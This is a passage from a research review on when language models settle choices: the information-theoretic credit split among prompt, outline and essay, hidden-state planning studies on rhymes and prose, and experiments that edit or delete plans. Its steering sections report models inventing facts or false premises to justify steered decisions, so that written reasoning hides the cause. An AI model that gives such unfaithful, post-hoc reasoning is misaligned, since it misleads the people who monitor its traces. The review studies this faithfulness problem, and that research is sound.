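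### Measuring how much was decided at each stage

Information theory offers a way to measure where a verdict was decided. The *entropy* of the verdict is the uncertainty of someone who knows how often each verdict occurs but has not seen the prompt:

H(Y) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

If essays split evenly for and against closure, the entropy is 1 bit. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a certain verdict has none. Write H(Y | X) for the average uncertainty that remains after this observer reads the prompt, and H(Y | X, P) for what remains after they read the outline too. *Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty at each step:

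I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

I(Y; P | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, P)

Adding these two lines cancels H(Y | X), and rearranging gives:

H(Y) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; P | X) + H(Y | X, P)

The prompt comes first, then the outline, then the essay, so the three terms measure how much of the verdict was decided before the plan, in it and after it.

Suppose half of the prompts come from shopkeepers and half from cyclists. The model recommends keeping the street open in 90 per cent of its outlines for shopkeepers and closing it in 90 per cent of those for cyclists. One essay in fifty reverses its outline's recommendation. The essays split evenly overall, so H(Y) is 1 bit. A shopkeeper gets an essay in favour of closure 11.6 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02), and a cyclist gets one against it equally often, so reading the prompt leaves 0.52 bits of uncertainty. Reading the outline as well leaves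 0.14 bits, which come from the occasional reversals. The prompt therefore accounts for 0.48 of the original bit, the plan for 0.38 and the writing of the essay for 0.14.

These figures describe a collection of prompts. For a single prompt, X does not vary, so the first term is zero and the formula divides only the variation in verdicts among essays from that prompt. If those essays all reach the same verdict, there is no variation to divide.

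*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) uses an expression of the same form as I(Y; P | X) to measure how much a reasoning trace adds about the correct answer beyond what the question provides. For an outline, the term likewise measures only what the outline adds to the prompt, so any information about the verdict that appears in both is attributed to the prompt.

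*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives a finer breakdown, separating information that only one source provides, information that two sources share, and information available only when the two are combined. I(Y; X) is the information that only the prompt provides plus what it shares with the outline. I(Y; P | X) is the information that only the outline provides plus what is available only from the combination.

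This way of dividing the credit is right when the aim is to find where the model made a decision, because the prompt comes before the plan. Suppose users' opinions are evenly split and the model's plan randomly says either "recommendation: agree with the user" or "recommendation: disagree with the user". Neither the user's opinion nor the plan predicts the verdict alone, but together they determine it. The formula assigns the whole bit to the plan, which is where the model made the choice.

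### Four systems with perfect adherence

Consider four systems whose essays all follow their outlines perfectly. In each system, half of the essays favour closure.

- In system A, the model picks a verdict at random while writing the outline, then copies it into the essay.
- In system B, the user's request fixes the verdict. The model puts it in the outline, but takes it from the request again when writing the essay.
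- In system C, the user's request also fixes the verdict in the outline, but the model copies it from the outline into the essay.
- In system D, the outline has only the heading "recommendation", and the model picks a verdict at random while writing the essay.

| System | Bits decided before the plan | Bits decided in the plan | Bits decided after the plan | Effect of reversing the verdict in the plan |
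|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | The essay's verdict reverses |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | The essay's verdict stays the same |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | The essay's verdict reverses |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | The plan has no verdict to reverse |

In A, the prompt leaves one full bit of uncertainty and the outline removes it. In B and C, the prompt already removes all of it. In D, someone who has read both the prompt and the outline can still only guess. Rewording the heading in D would leave the essays evenly split. Adding a verdict would create a different kind of plan, and the description of D doesn't determine how the model would respond to that plan.

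B and C produce identical records. In half of them, the request, the outline and the essay all favour closure, and in the other half all three oppose it. Reading more records won't distinguish the two systems, and neither will resampling essays from the outlines that the model normally writes. The systems differ only in how they respond to a combination that never occurs naturally, such as a request for closure followed by an outline against it, so an experimenter has to create one by editing the outline. Jia and colleagues make the same point about reasoning traces, where transcripts alone don't reveal dependence either.

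*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in driving models that state a manoeuvre before they steer. If the words control the steering, replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" should make the car turn right. But a model's words could match its driving perfectly even if it worked out the steering without using the words, as in system B.

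I(Y; P | X) does not distinguish B from C. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) explains more generally that a variable that exactly copies another adds no information about an outcome once the other is known, even if it strongly influences that outcome. By the paper's criteria for causal strength, the outline's influence on the verdict is 1 bit in C, as it is in A, although I(Y; P | X) is zero in C. The criteria also require causal strength to be at least as large as I(Y; P | X), so a positive value is evidence of dependence, but a value of zero is compatible with either strong dependence or none.

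Whether the verdict depends on the plan is separate from where the verdict is decided. The verdict depends on the plan in both A and C, but the model decides it in the plan in A, while the prompt determines it in C. The prompt also determines the verdict in B, but there the essay doesn't depend on the plan.

The causal structures capture only dependence. Bao and colleagues test the arrows that lead to the answer, and by that standard both A and C are chains. The confidence measurements of Lewis-Lim and colleagues do not capture dependence. Stable confidence shows that the reasoning added little to what the model could already get from the prompt, but system C, whose answer depends on its reasoning, would also produce it. The results for QwQ-32B are good evidence that the answer formed early, but they do not show that the model would have given the same answer after different reasoning.

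When a model reasons before writing an outline, the reasoning has to count as a separate stage between X and P. Suppose the reasoning settles on a verdict at random, and the model then takes the verdict from the reasoning for both the outline and the essay. I(Y; P | X) will be 1 bit, even though editing the outline will not change the essay. Fu and colleagues make a similar distinction between a model's initial thinking and the steps it presents with its answer. On multiplication problems, putting random content into DeepSeek-R1's thinking lowered its accuracy only from 99.0 to 98.8 per cent, but doing the same to the presented steps lowered it to 65.2 per cent.

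The bits don't measure completeness either. If a version of system A signalled its verdict only through the order of the headings, the model would still decide the full bit in the plan, but a human reader would not find the verdict there. Even the original system A can produce an outline that misstates the reason for its verdict. For example, the outline might read "keep the street open, because shops would lose customers" when the model picked that verdict at random.

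## Choices settled in hidden states before they appear in the text

A model could reach a verdict from the prompt and hold it in its hidden states, where no reader would see it, before writing any of the outline. To find out whether models hold later choices this way, researchers have mostly studied text with no written plan, particularly rhyming couplets. The first line of a couplet determines the sound that must end the second, several words before the model writes that ending.

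### Planning a rhyme

The best-known study is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, its hidden states contained features for both "rabbit" and "habit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected features for "green", the model wrote that word even though it doesn't rhyme.

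Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But two candidates were present at the line break, so the model had narrowed the choice without settling it. Maar and colleagues also point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

Their own study used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds and used most of them to make vectors that steer a model from one sound to another. They then added a vector at a single token while the model completed a couplet. Adding it at the last word of the first line made most models rhyme with the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring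 above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the earlier words in the second line suited the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme sound, the models chose that sound about as often as they chose the original sound for ordinary lines. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in these models, though weaker in the small ones.

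Changing the hidden state at the word "wing" can change the rhyme even if the model doesn't plan ahead, because that state represents the word itself and the model may use it only when it chooses the rhyming word. A line break has no sound of its own, so a model that relies on rhyme information there must have moved it there first. In Maar and colleagues' study, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

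In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the line break more closely in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word and tested them on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break were clearly more accurate than probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the difference grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

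Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched hidden states from one run into the other. Patching at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where patching the most effective layer made 63 per cent of completions rhyme with the other line. In every other model, replacing the line-break states at all layers at once produced the other rhyme in at most 7 per cent of completions. Those models kept taking the sound from the first line's last word.

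The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of lines and has a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78 per cent, but the contrast with the other models is far larger than that uncertainty. Ma and Rui also found that in Gemma-3-27B the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, where patching the rhyme word stops working and patching the line break starts to work. Five attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, account for about 90 per cent of the effect at the line break.

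In both Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could decode the rhyme from the hidden states at the line break, yet changing those states had almost no effect. Decoding a plan from hidden states therefore does not show that the model uses it. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may pick up the information passively, because attention there takes in the preceding word.

### Why the rhyme studies disagree

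In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for a hidden plan. The plan must cause the model to produce a particular later word or concept (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word or concept (backward planning). They note that a probe could predict many later tokens from a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though this task requires no planning.

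They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before it reaches "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an". Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made it more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often got the article wrong. In these tests, the hidden representation of a planned word affected the word immediately before it.

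The same models mostly chose their rhymes late. Hanna and Ameisen traced how the larger ones completed couplets and found features that became active near the end of the second line. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieved the sound it needed. Changing the sound features there changed the rhyme about 40 per cent of the time in the larger models, which satisfies the first condition. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain, but they suited the new rhyme no better than the old words. With steering still on, the models produced the new rhyme about equally often from either version of the line.

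This seems to contradict the fill-in test of Maar and colleagues, but the two tests differ in sensitivity. The fill-in test removes both the first line and the steering, so only the wording of the second line can favour the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering keeps pushing the model towards the new sound and could hide a small contribution from the wording. Both results would make sense if these models adjusted their wording slightly. Hanna and Ameisen did find some features in the larger models that promoted a specific word shortly before it appeared and led to phrases such as "in the night". When they activated such features in ordinary story prose, at most about 10 per cent of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and led up to it with fitting words.

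*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B, which is probably much smaller than Haiku. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The paper counts a model as planning only if a feature points to a specific later word, and suppressing that feature early removes the later word from the output and changes both the next word and at least one word in between. No feature met these criteria for the couplet. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so Nainani and colleagues describe the line as improvised.

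On short programming problems, Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. In one problem, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma earlier in the line. After the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. It left out the sorting rule, and the program failed its test.

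The five studies looked for different things in different places:

| Study | What the model must hold in advance | Where researchers intervened | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | A specific word | The line break | Claude 3.5 Haiku holds candidate words and adapts the line to them |
| Maar and colleagues | A rhyme sound | The last word of the first line, or the line break | Steering works at the last word in all 23 models, and at the line break mainly in two |
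| Ma and Rui | A rhyme sound | The last word of the first line, or the line break | Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A rhyme sound, with wording that suits it | The end of the first line | Larger Qwen-3 models hold the sound but hardly adapt the wording |
| Nainani and colleagues | A specific word that shapes the words before it | Wherever a feature for the word was active | Gemma-2-2B improvises |

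Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. A model that keeps a rhyme sound available and chooses the word at the end of the line is planning by the standard of the first-line steering tests, but improvising by that of Nainani and colleagues. Both groups that steered at the line break found an effect in Gemma 3 27B, so the studies agree where they overlap most closely. Some of the differences are between the models themselves, since Haiku and Gemma 2 2B behaved differently on the same couplet. Haiku is the strongest case of hidden planning in the full sense, and Gemma 3 27B is good evidence that an open model can move a constraint to a new position and use it from there.

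Rhyme is also an unusually favourable task for finding early choices, because the poem's form requires a particular sound later on. Ma and Rui ran the same kind of probe on general text. By eight tokens ahead, roughly the distance to the rhyme in their couplets, the probes did no better than guesses based on token frequency.

### Paragraphs and whole responses

A model's hidden states might encode the topic of the next paragraph but none of its exact words, so predicting an exact word is a harsh test for prose. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for this broader information in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. They recorded its hidden states at paragraph breaks and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from them.

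One method transplanted the hidden states into a copy of the model with an almost blank prompt and let it write. The other trained a linear map from the hidden states to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate program turned back into text. On a scale of similarity to the real next paragraph, the transplant scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55, compared with 0.20 for a blank prompt and 0.82 for regenerating the paragraph with its full context. Showing the model the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, so the hidden states helped about as much as those tokens did.

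The methods mostly recovered the topic. A judge model found that 76 per cent of the paragraphs from the trained map were at least in a field related to the original, but only 3 per cent shared details with some supporting facts. The transplant did worse on topic, at 43 per cent, and better on detail, at 15 per cent. Even among regenerated paragraphs, only 79 per cent reached that level of detail, so the model leaves some detail undecided until it writes.

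Pochinkov and colleagues then tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. Another model had written the reference outlines from the finished texts, so they were summaries rather than plans that Llama had written. The decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately in 54 per cent of cases, but only 24 per cent had even minimal overlap in detail.

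The first of these figures may overstate how much the model had planned. The prompts gave a title and a short list of topics to cover, so a decoder could recover the subject just by detecting the request in the hidden states. The result doesn't show that the model had added a plan of its own.

Pochinkov and colleagues tested when the next paragraph's topic appears in the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. They used texts with two paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. They transplanted the hidden states from individual tokens around the paragraph break and compared the resulting text with the second paragraph. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity was 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They call this just-in-time planning.

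The score before the break may also be low because a model that continues from the middle of a paragraph will naturally finish that paragraph, even if its hidden states also contain something about the next one. The experiment shows when the next topic starts to dominate what the model writes, which is somewhat different from when information about it first becomes available. Pochinkov and colleagues also leave open how much the signals they decode affect what the model writes next.

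In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claim that models plan at least part of their response while reading the prompt. They trained probes on the prompt's hidden states in eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted how long a response would be, how many steps a solution would take, which animal would appear in a story and which answer would follow an explanation. For length, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome in Qwen2-7B-Instruct was 0.85, and 0.64 on prompts from a different collection.

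Some of these broad properties of a response follow closely from the request. For example, a hard mathematics problem takes more steps than an easy one. The models also used greedy decoding, so each prompt had exactly one response. Every property of that response was therefore predictable in principle, and the probes show which ones a small classifier can extract.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test and confirmed that a probe on Llama-3-8B could predict which of four animals would appear in the next sentence of a story. Then they paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the hidden states at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in every model they tested, and usually the animal didn't change. The sentences also showed little sign of preparation for a particular animal. One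 introduced "a small, curious fox", but "small, curious" would fit many animals.

The model could still attend to the rest of the original prompt, so the prompt may well have determined the animal that way. But the experiment shows that the states the probe used did not control the choice. As with the rhymes at the line break, a probe could decode information that the model barely used.

The weak results at this scale are good news for someone who asks a model for an outline, because writing the outline may settle some of the essay's choices that the hidden states have not. At the end of the main-street prompt, the hidden states probably contain the subject and perhaps the rough length of the essay, but on this evidence they contain little about what the third section will argue. If the model writes "air: fewer cars, but more traffic on the ring road" in an outline, that detail stays in the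 context and is available hundreds of words later, when the model starts the section.

That conclusion is tentative, because a simple decoder can miss information and Llama-3.2-3B is much smaller than the models people now use for long documents. Among the Qwen-3 models, planning for single words increased with size. The conclusion also applies better to the content of sections than to a verdict, since "for" or "against" takes far less information to represent than the details of a paragraph.

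### Choices made before written reasoning

The best evidence about simple choices comes from models that reason in writing before they act or answer. These reasoning traces differ from outlines, but in both, the text appears to lead up to a choice that the model may already have made.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first token of reasoning. The probes predicted the eventual decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing would give 0.5.

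About 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, the probes' scores dropped, but they recovered by the end. The decision the probes read before the reasoning matched the one they read at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then built a steering vector from the hidden states before the reasoning and used it to push models towards or away from calling a tool. They report that it flipped between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest settings with reasoning on, the range was 11 to 79 per cent. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

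The reasoning often adapted to the new decision. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it noted the same problem but then reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, they judged that the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. Someone reading only the trace would see an argument for the tool call and no sign of the steering vector that caused it.

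This is strong evidence that a direction in the hidden states can control a decision and change the written reasoning to match. It is weaker evidence that the model had decided before the reasoning began, because the researchers added the vector both while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote. The reasoning may even have helped the steering work. On the same benchmark, the strongest steering towards a tool call flipped 62 per cent of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on and 29 per cent with it off. If the vector had replaced a decision the model had already made, turning reasoning off should have made less difference.

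*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* found similar signals in five smaller chat models on yes-or-no questions. Before any reasoning, probes predicted the answer almost perfectly on whether a sentence contained an anachronism (AUCs of 0.988 to 1.000), but less well on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88). Reasoning also helped most on deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65 to 90 per cent, while its accuracy on anachronisms barely changed. When a model needs the written steps to reach an answer, its hidden states reveal less of the answer beforehand.

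The researchers also altered the written reasoning. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach the same answer without it. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, so a model can have an answer available before it reasons and still follow written reasoning that contradicts that answer.

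Steering could also flip these answers, and the model sometimes wrote false premises to support the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases the reasoning remained true but the conclusion did not follow from it. This might mean that an early choice of answer can affect the final answer without passing through the written reasoning. But the steering also affected the tokens of the final answer, so it could have changed the answer directly. The paper does not establish whether steering changed an earlier commitment at all. The same method had little success in a model trained specifically to reason at length.

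### A choice that forms during the reasoning

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's choice forms as it reasons. In the experiment, gpt-oss-20b had to move through a small grid, collect a key and open a door, and it reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers stopped the reasoning at many points and made the model choose immediately between left, right, up and down. This shows what the model would do if it had to act at that moment, which a probe does not show.

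The model's eventual move had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average, and the last change came at a median of 49 per cent of the way through. In the 753 decisions where the model explicitly committed to a move in the text, its preference had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

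The model typically kept reasoning as if the question were open for several hundred words after the point at which it would already have given its final answer. But Okcu and colleagues identify this settling point in hindsight, so a model that was still wavering but happened not to change its answer again would also have one. The chance of a change between one test and the next fell from 13 per cent in the first tenth of the reasoning to 2 per cent in the last, which suggests that the preference grew stronger gradually. The model had also written half of its reasoning by the median settling point, so although it made its choice before announcing it, it mostly did not do so before reasoning.

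The team compared two ways of redirecting the model. The first combined the grid from one decision with the opening part of the reasoning from another. The model then gave the move associated with the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made on that grid only 0.13 to 0.17. The other method added a single sentence in favour of the model's second choice. This switched the choice every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when the probability was at least 0.95.

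Editing hidden states was much less effective. Over the last dozen reasoning tokens, adding a direction associated with another move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing those tokens' full hidden states at the best layer produced it in 20.8 per cent.

The comparison somewhat favors text. The borrowed reasoning was often far longer than twelve tokens, and the model can copy a move named just before it has to choose. The researchers also chose where to edit the hidden states because a probe could detect the model's decisiveness there, which is different from encoding the move itself. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show the information is unused. Still, the advantage of text makes sense because the model computes its preference from the tokens in its context. After an edit to a few hidden states, it can still recover its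 original choice from the rest of the text.

### Predictable choices and decisions

A probe may detect a predictable situation rather than a decision. Some prompts in the tool-calling tests offer no suitable tool, and a probe may pick up that mismatch before the model has chosen what to do. The evidence from anachronisms fits this reading, because *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* suggests that its probes found general concepts such as "impossible", from which an observer could infer the answer, rather than a separate record of the answer.

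This objection is sound about the hidden plan, but it is weaker on whether the prompt or the reasoning determined the answer. The same prompt always leaves the model in the same state, so a probe on that state cannot predict how answers vary from run to run. An AUC close to 1 therefore implies that the prompt had almost fixed the answer before the reasoning began, even if the model had not yet computed it. The reasoning could have contributed only a small part of the variation in answers across those prompts.

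To show that the early state itself holds the decision, researchers would have to change only the hidden states at the end of the prompt and see whether the final choice changes. Hanna and Ameisen's animal test came close to this design, and it mostly failed. The steering experiments on tool calls and quiz answers succeeded more often, but they kept applying the vectors while the models wrote.

The other objection is that tool calls and quiz answers differ from essays. They are usually choices between two options, one of which is often correct, so the prompt has a good chance of determining the choice. An essay on the main street has no correct verdict, and its outline contains many other choices. None of the models in these experiments wrote an outline and then an essay from it.

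The comparison fits some requests better than others. A request for an essay against closure determines the verdict, much as a missing tool determines the decision about a tool call. A neutral request to weigh the evidence is more like the logic problems, where the answer was harder to decode from hidden states in advance and the written steps contributed more to it.

Of Dong and colleagues' tasks, the closest to an essay with a verdict had models discuss a factual statement and then agree or disagree with it. Probes on the prompt did better than guessing, but they predicted whether the model's position would be factually correct, not which side it would take. That test can't be applied to a question such as whether to close a street, where neither side is simply correct.

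## Testing whether the text depends on the plan

An experimenter cannot tell from records alone whether an essay's verdict came from the outline (system C above) or from the request (system B), and so has to change the plan and see whether the text changes too.

### Edited plans for summaries

Researchers edited the plans of summarising models before chat models became common. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained a model to read a document, write an *entity chain* (the names, dates and numbers to mention in the summary, in order) and then write the summary.

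The chains sometimes contained details that the document did not support. For a football story, the model wrote the chain "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two" and then a summary saying that Walsall had signed Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. Neither "Liam" nor "two" came from the article. When the researchers deleted both from the chain, the model wrote that Walsall had signed "Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer". The new summary left out the unsupported details but added the free transfer, which the edited chain did not mention.

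The names, dates and numbers in a large set of one-sentence news summaries clearly depended on the plan. The team made the same kind of edit to the model's chains for these summaries, deleting every entity that was missing from the article. The share of entities in the model's summaries that also appeared in the article rose from 75 to 94 per cent where the human-written summary used only entities from the article, and from 36 to 75 per cent for the remaining articles. When the team instead replaced the model's chains with chains taken from the human summaries, the match between the entities in the two sets of summaries rose from 55 to 99 on a scale from 0 to 100.

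Some edits to the chain changed only the wording of the summary, such as swapping "Browne" and "BP" in a story about Lord Browne, the former head of BP. Given the chain "Brent Crude, Unions", the model wrongly attributed the story's warning to "the former chief executive of the Unions" to fit the plan.

In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2022), Narayan, Maynez and colleagues replaced the chains with *blueprints*, which are lists of questions and answers that the summary should cover. They considered having the model write from the blueprint alone, but decided that this would rely too much on the blueprint being accurate and complete. Their main design therefore also gives the model the source document.

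They argue that a blueprint explains the summary because an error in the plan will lead to an error in the text. Whether this holds depends on the design. One of their variants writes the answers and then the summary, and produces the questions in a separate run, so the questions cannot have influenced the summary. A reader who sees the complete blueprint above the summary could not tell this.

In *Text-Blueprint* (2023), Huot, Maynez and colleagues turned blueprints into an interactive tool. For the query "Why is the sky blue?", the model's first question-answer pair was wrong, even though its answer appeared in the sources. When the user removed the pair, the new summary did not contain the error. Users could also add questions for the summary to cover, and it did. Huot and colleagues report that automatically removing pairs whose answers are missing from the sources makes summaries more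 accurate, but they leave measuring the effect of human edits to future work.

These edits are good evidence that the text depends on the plan, but the models' training was unusual. Every training plan came from the summary that followed it, so following the plan always helped the model produce the target summary. A general chat model may follow its outlines less closely. The edits also mostly changed which facts a short summary mentions, which is different from reversing an essay's position.

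### Deleting the plan

The simplest test is to have the model write without a plan. If the text changes, having a plan made a difference, but the cause could be the plan's content, the additional tokens or writing in stages. If the text stays the same, the model can produce it without the plan, but may still use the plan when it has one.

For the main-street essay, deleting the outline may not reveal that the verdict depends on it, even if the dependence is complete. Suppose a model picks a verdict for or against closure at random in its outline and always follows it in the essay. Without an outline, it might pick at random while writing the essay. Half of the essays would then favour closure with or without an outline, although every essay written from an outline took its verdict from that outline.

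Another difficulty is that most deletion studies compare separately trained models. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer queries from web passages, with and without a list of questions as a plan. An automatic checker scored how well the sources supported the text. Among models that cite their sources, the one without a plan scored 86.7 out of 100, and the two with plans scored 88.1 and 88.0. The plans added little on this measure, but because the first model had learned to write without a plan, the result does not show how much the other two relied on theirs.

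Studies of stories have similar limits. *TaleFrame* (2025) trained versions of one model with different parts of the story specification missing. Relationships and entities had the greatest overall effect on quality, while the outline mainly affected readability. In *MUSE* (2026), a larger writing system, removing the outline stages lowered quality more than removing either of two other components. But the outline stages also included world-building and designing character arcs, so the loss cannot be attributed to the outline alone.

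Liu and colleagues found that programming agents given no plan still tended to go through the four standard steps for fixing a bug, so an agent can score well for adherence to a plan it has never seen. They think the models learned this sequence in training. When the team supplied a plan with one step missing, the agents followed the remaining steps almost perfectly, and some models did worse with the incomplete plan than with no plan.

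Researchers can also delete one line of the plan at a time. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) do this with reasoning traces in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They keep the later text fixed, remove one earlier unit, such as a sentence, and compute how much less probable the later text becomes. This takes about one pass through the model per unit, so an outline of ten lines and an essay of forty sentences would take about fifty passes. Regenerating the essay many times after each deletion would take far more computation.

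The method explains only the particular text that the model wrote, so it can overstate the plan's influence on the essay's position. Removing "recommendation: keep the street open" from the outline might make the exact closing sentence less likely, even if the model would still oppose closure in other words. The method can also understate the plan's influence. By the closing sentence, the context already contains several paragraphs opposing closure, so deleting the outline's recommendation at that point may have little effect, even if it is the reason those paragraphs exist.

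### Replay pairing

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) had the same problem in measuring how long a plan influences an agent. In the study, Llama-3.1-70B carried out household tasks in a text-based environment, such as heating an object and putting it away. Before its second action, the model received a message asking for a step-by-step plan, which then stayed in its history.

Their method, *replay pairing*, compares two versions of the history before each action. Version A contains the request for a plan and the model's reply. Version B leaves both out but repeats everything else from A, including its actions, observations and the thoughts the model wrote before acting. The researchers run the model on each version and record the hidden states just before it would write its next action. They then compute:

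contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

Here h_A and h_B are the hidden states for the two versions, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. A contrast of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a contrast of 1 means they are at right angles. The researchers discard whatever the model writes from version B, so both histories always follow the actions from A.

The contrast, averaged over 15 layers and 80 tasks, was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In a smaller Llama model, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068. Before the plan it was practically zero because the two histories were still identical.

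The fall has several possible causes besides the content of the plan. Version A is longer, so its tokens occupy different positions. At the first action, the histories also end differently, because A's ends with an exchange about planning. By the second action, both end with the same action and observation. The thoughts copied from A into B may repeat parts of the plan. Mehta and Datta list these confounds and say that separating them would require further controls, such as filler of the same length or a shuffled plan.

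A plan's effect does not always fade after one step. In an exploratory test on 15 tasks, Qwen3-32B reasoned before it acted, and its contrast grew over time, reaching about 0.13 by the last actions measured. The tasks ran for longer and the model was different, so this is not a controlled comparison.

A small contrast does not show that the model has forgotten the plan. In version B, the model never saw the plan, so the experiment does not compare remembering with forgetting. B also contains an action that the plan may have caused. If the plan was "go to the fridge" and the agent is now at the fridge, the two histories agree because both already include the plan's effect. A contrast of 0.110 still corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees, which could be enough to change the next action, though the measurements do not show whether it was.

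Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when old messages really disappear. The agent succeeded in 56.7 per cent of runs with its full history and in 22.0 per cent when it kept only its instructions and the four latest messages. When it also kept the plan, it succeeded in 20.7 per cent. The agent evidently needed something in the lost history that the plan did not contain. The test cannot show how much the plan contributed, because no version removed only the plan.

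### Generic, shuffled and mismatched plans

Replacing a plan avoids some of the problems of deleting it, because the model still receives text where a plan would normally be. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* compares three kinds of replacement, though in mathematics rather than prose. The researchers trained four models to write a *preplan*, an analysis of the type of problem, the useful tools and the likely pitfalls, before writing a plan and working out the solution. Training rewarded plans that followed from the preplan.

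At test time, the researchers replaced the preplan with a generic, shuffled or mismatched one and let the model write everything after it. The generic preplan was a placeholder with no content, the shuffled one had the model's own sentences in a different order, and the mismatched one came from another problem. The table gives the percentage of the 500 problems in MATH-500 that the model solved, taking its most common answer from 16 attempts. The last row gives results for the models before this training, without a preplan.

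| Preplan | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 97.2 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 65.8 |
| Shuffled | 96.4 | 82.6 | 87.2 | 57.8 |
| Generic | 94.2 | 80.2 | 86.4 | 59.4 |
| Mismatched | 46.8 | 27.8 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| None (original model) | 96.0 | 80.6 | 87.0 | 55.2 |

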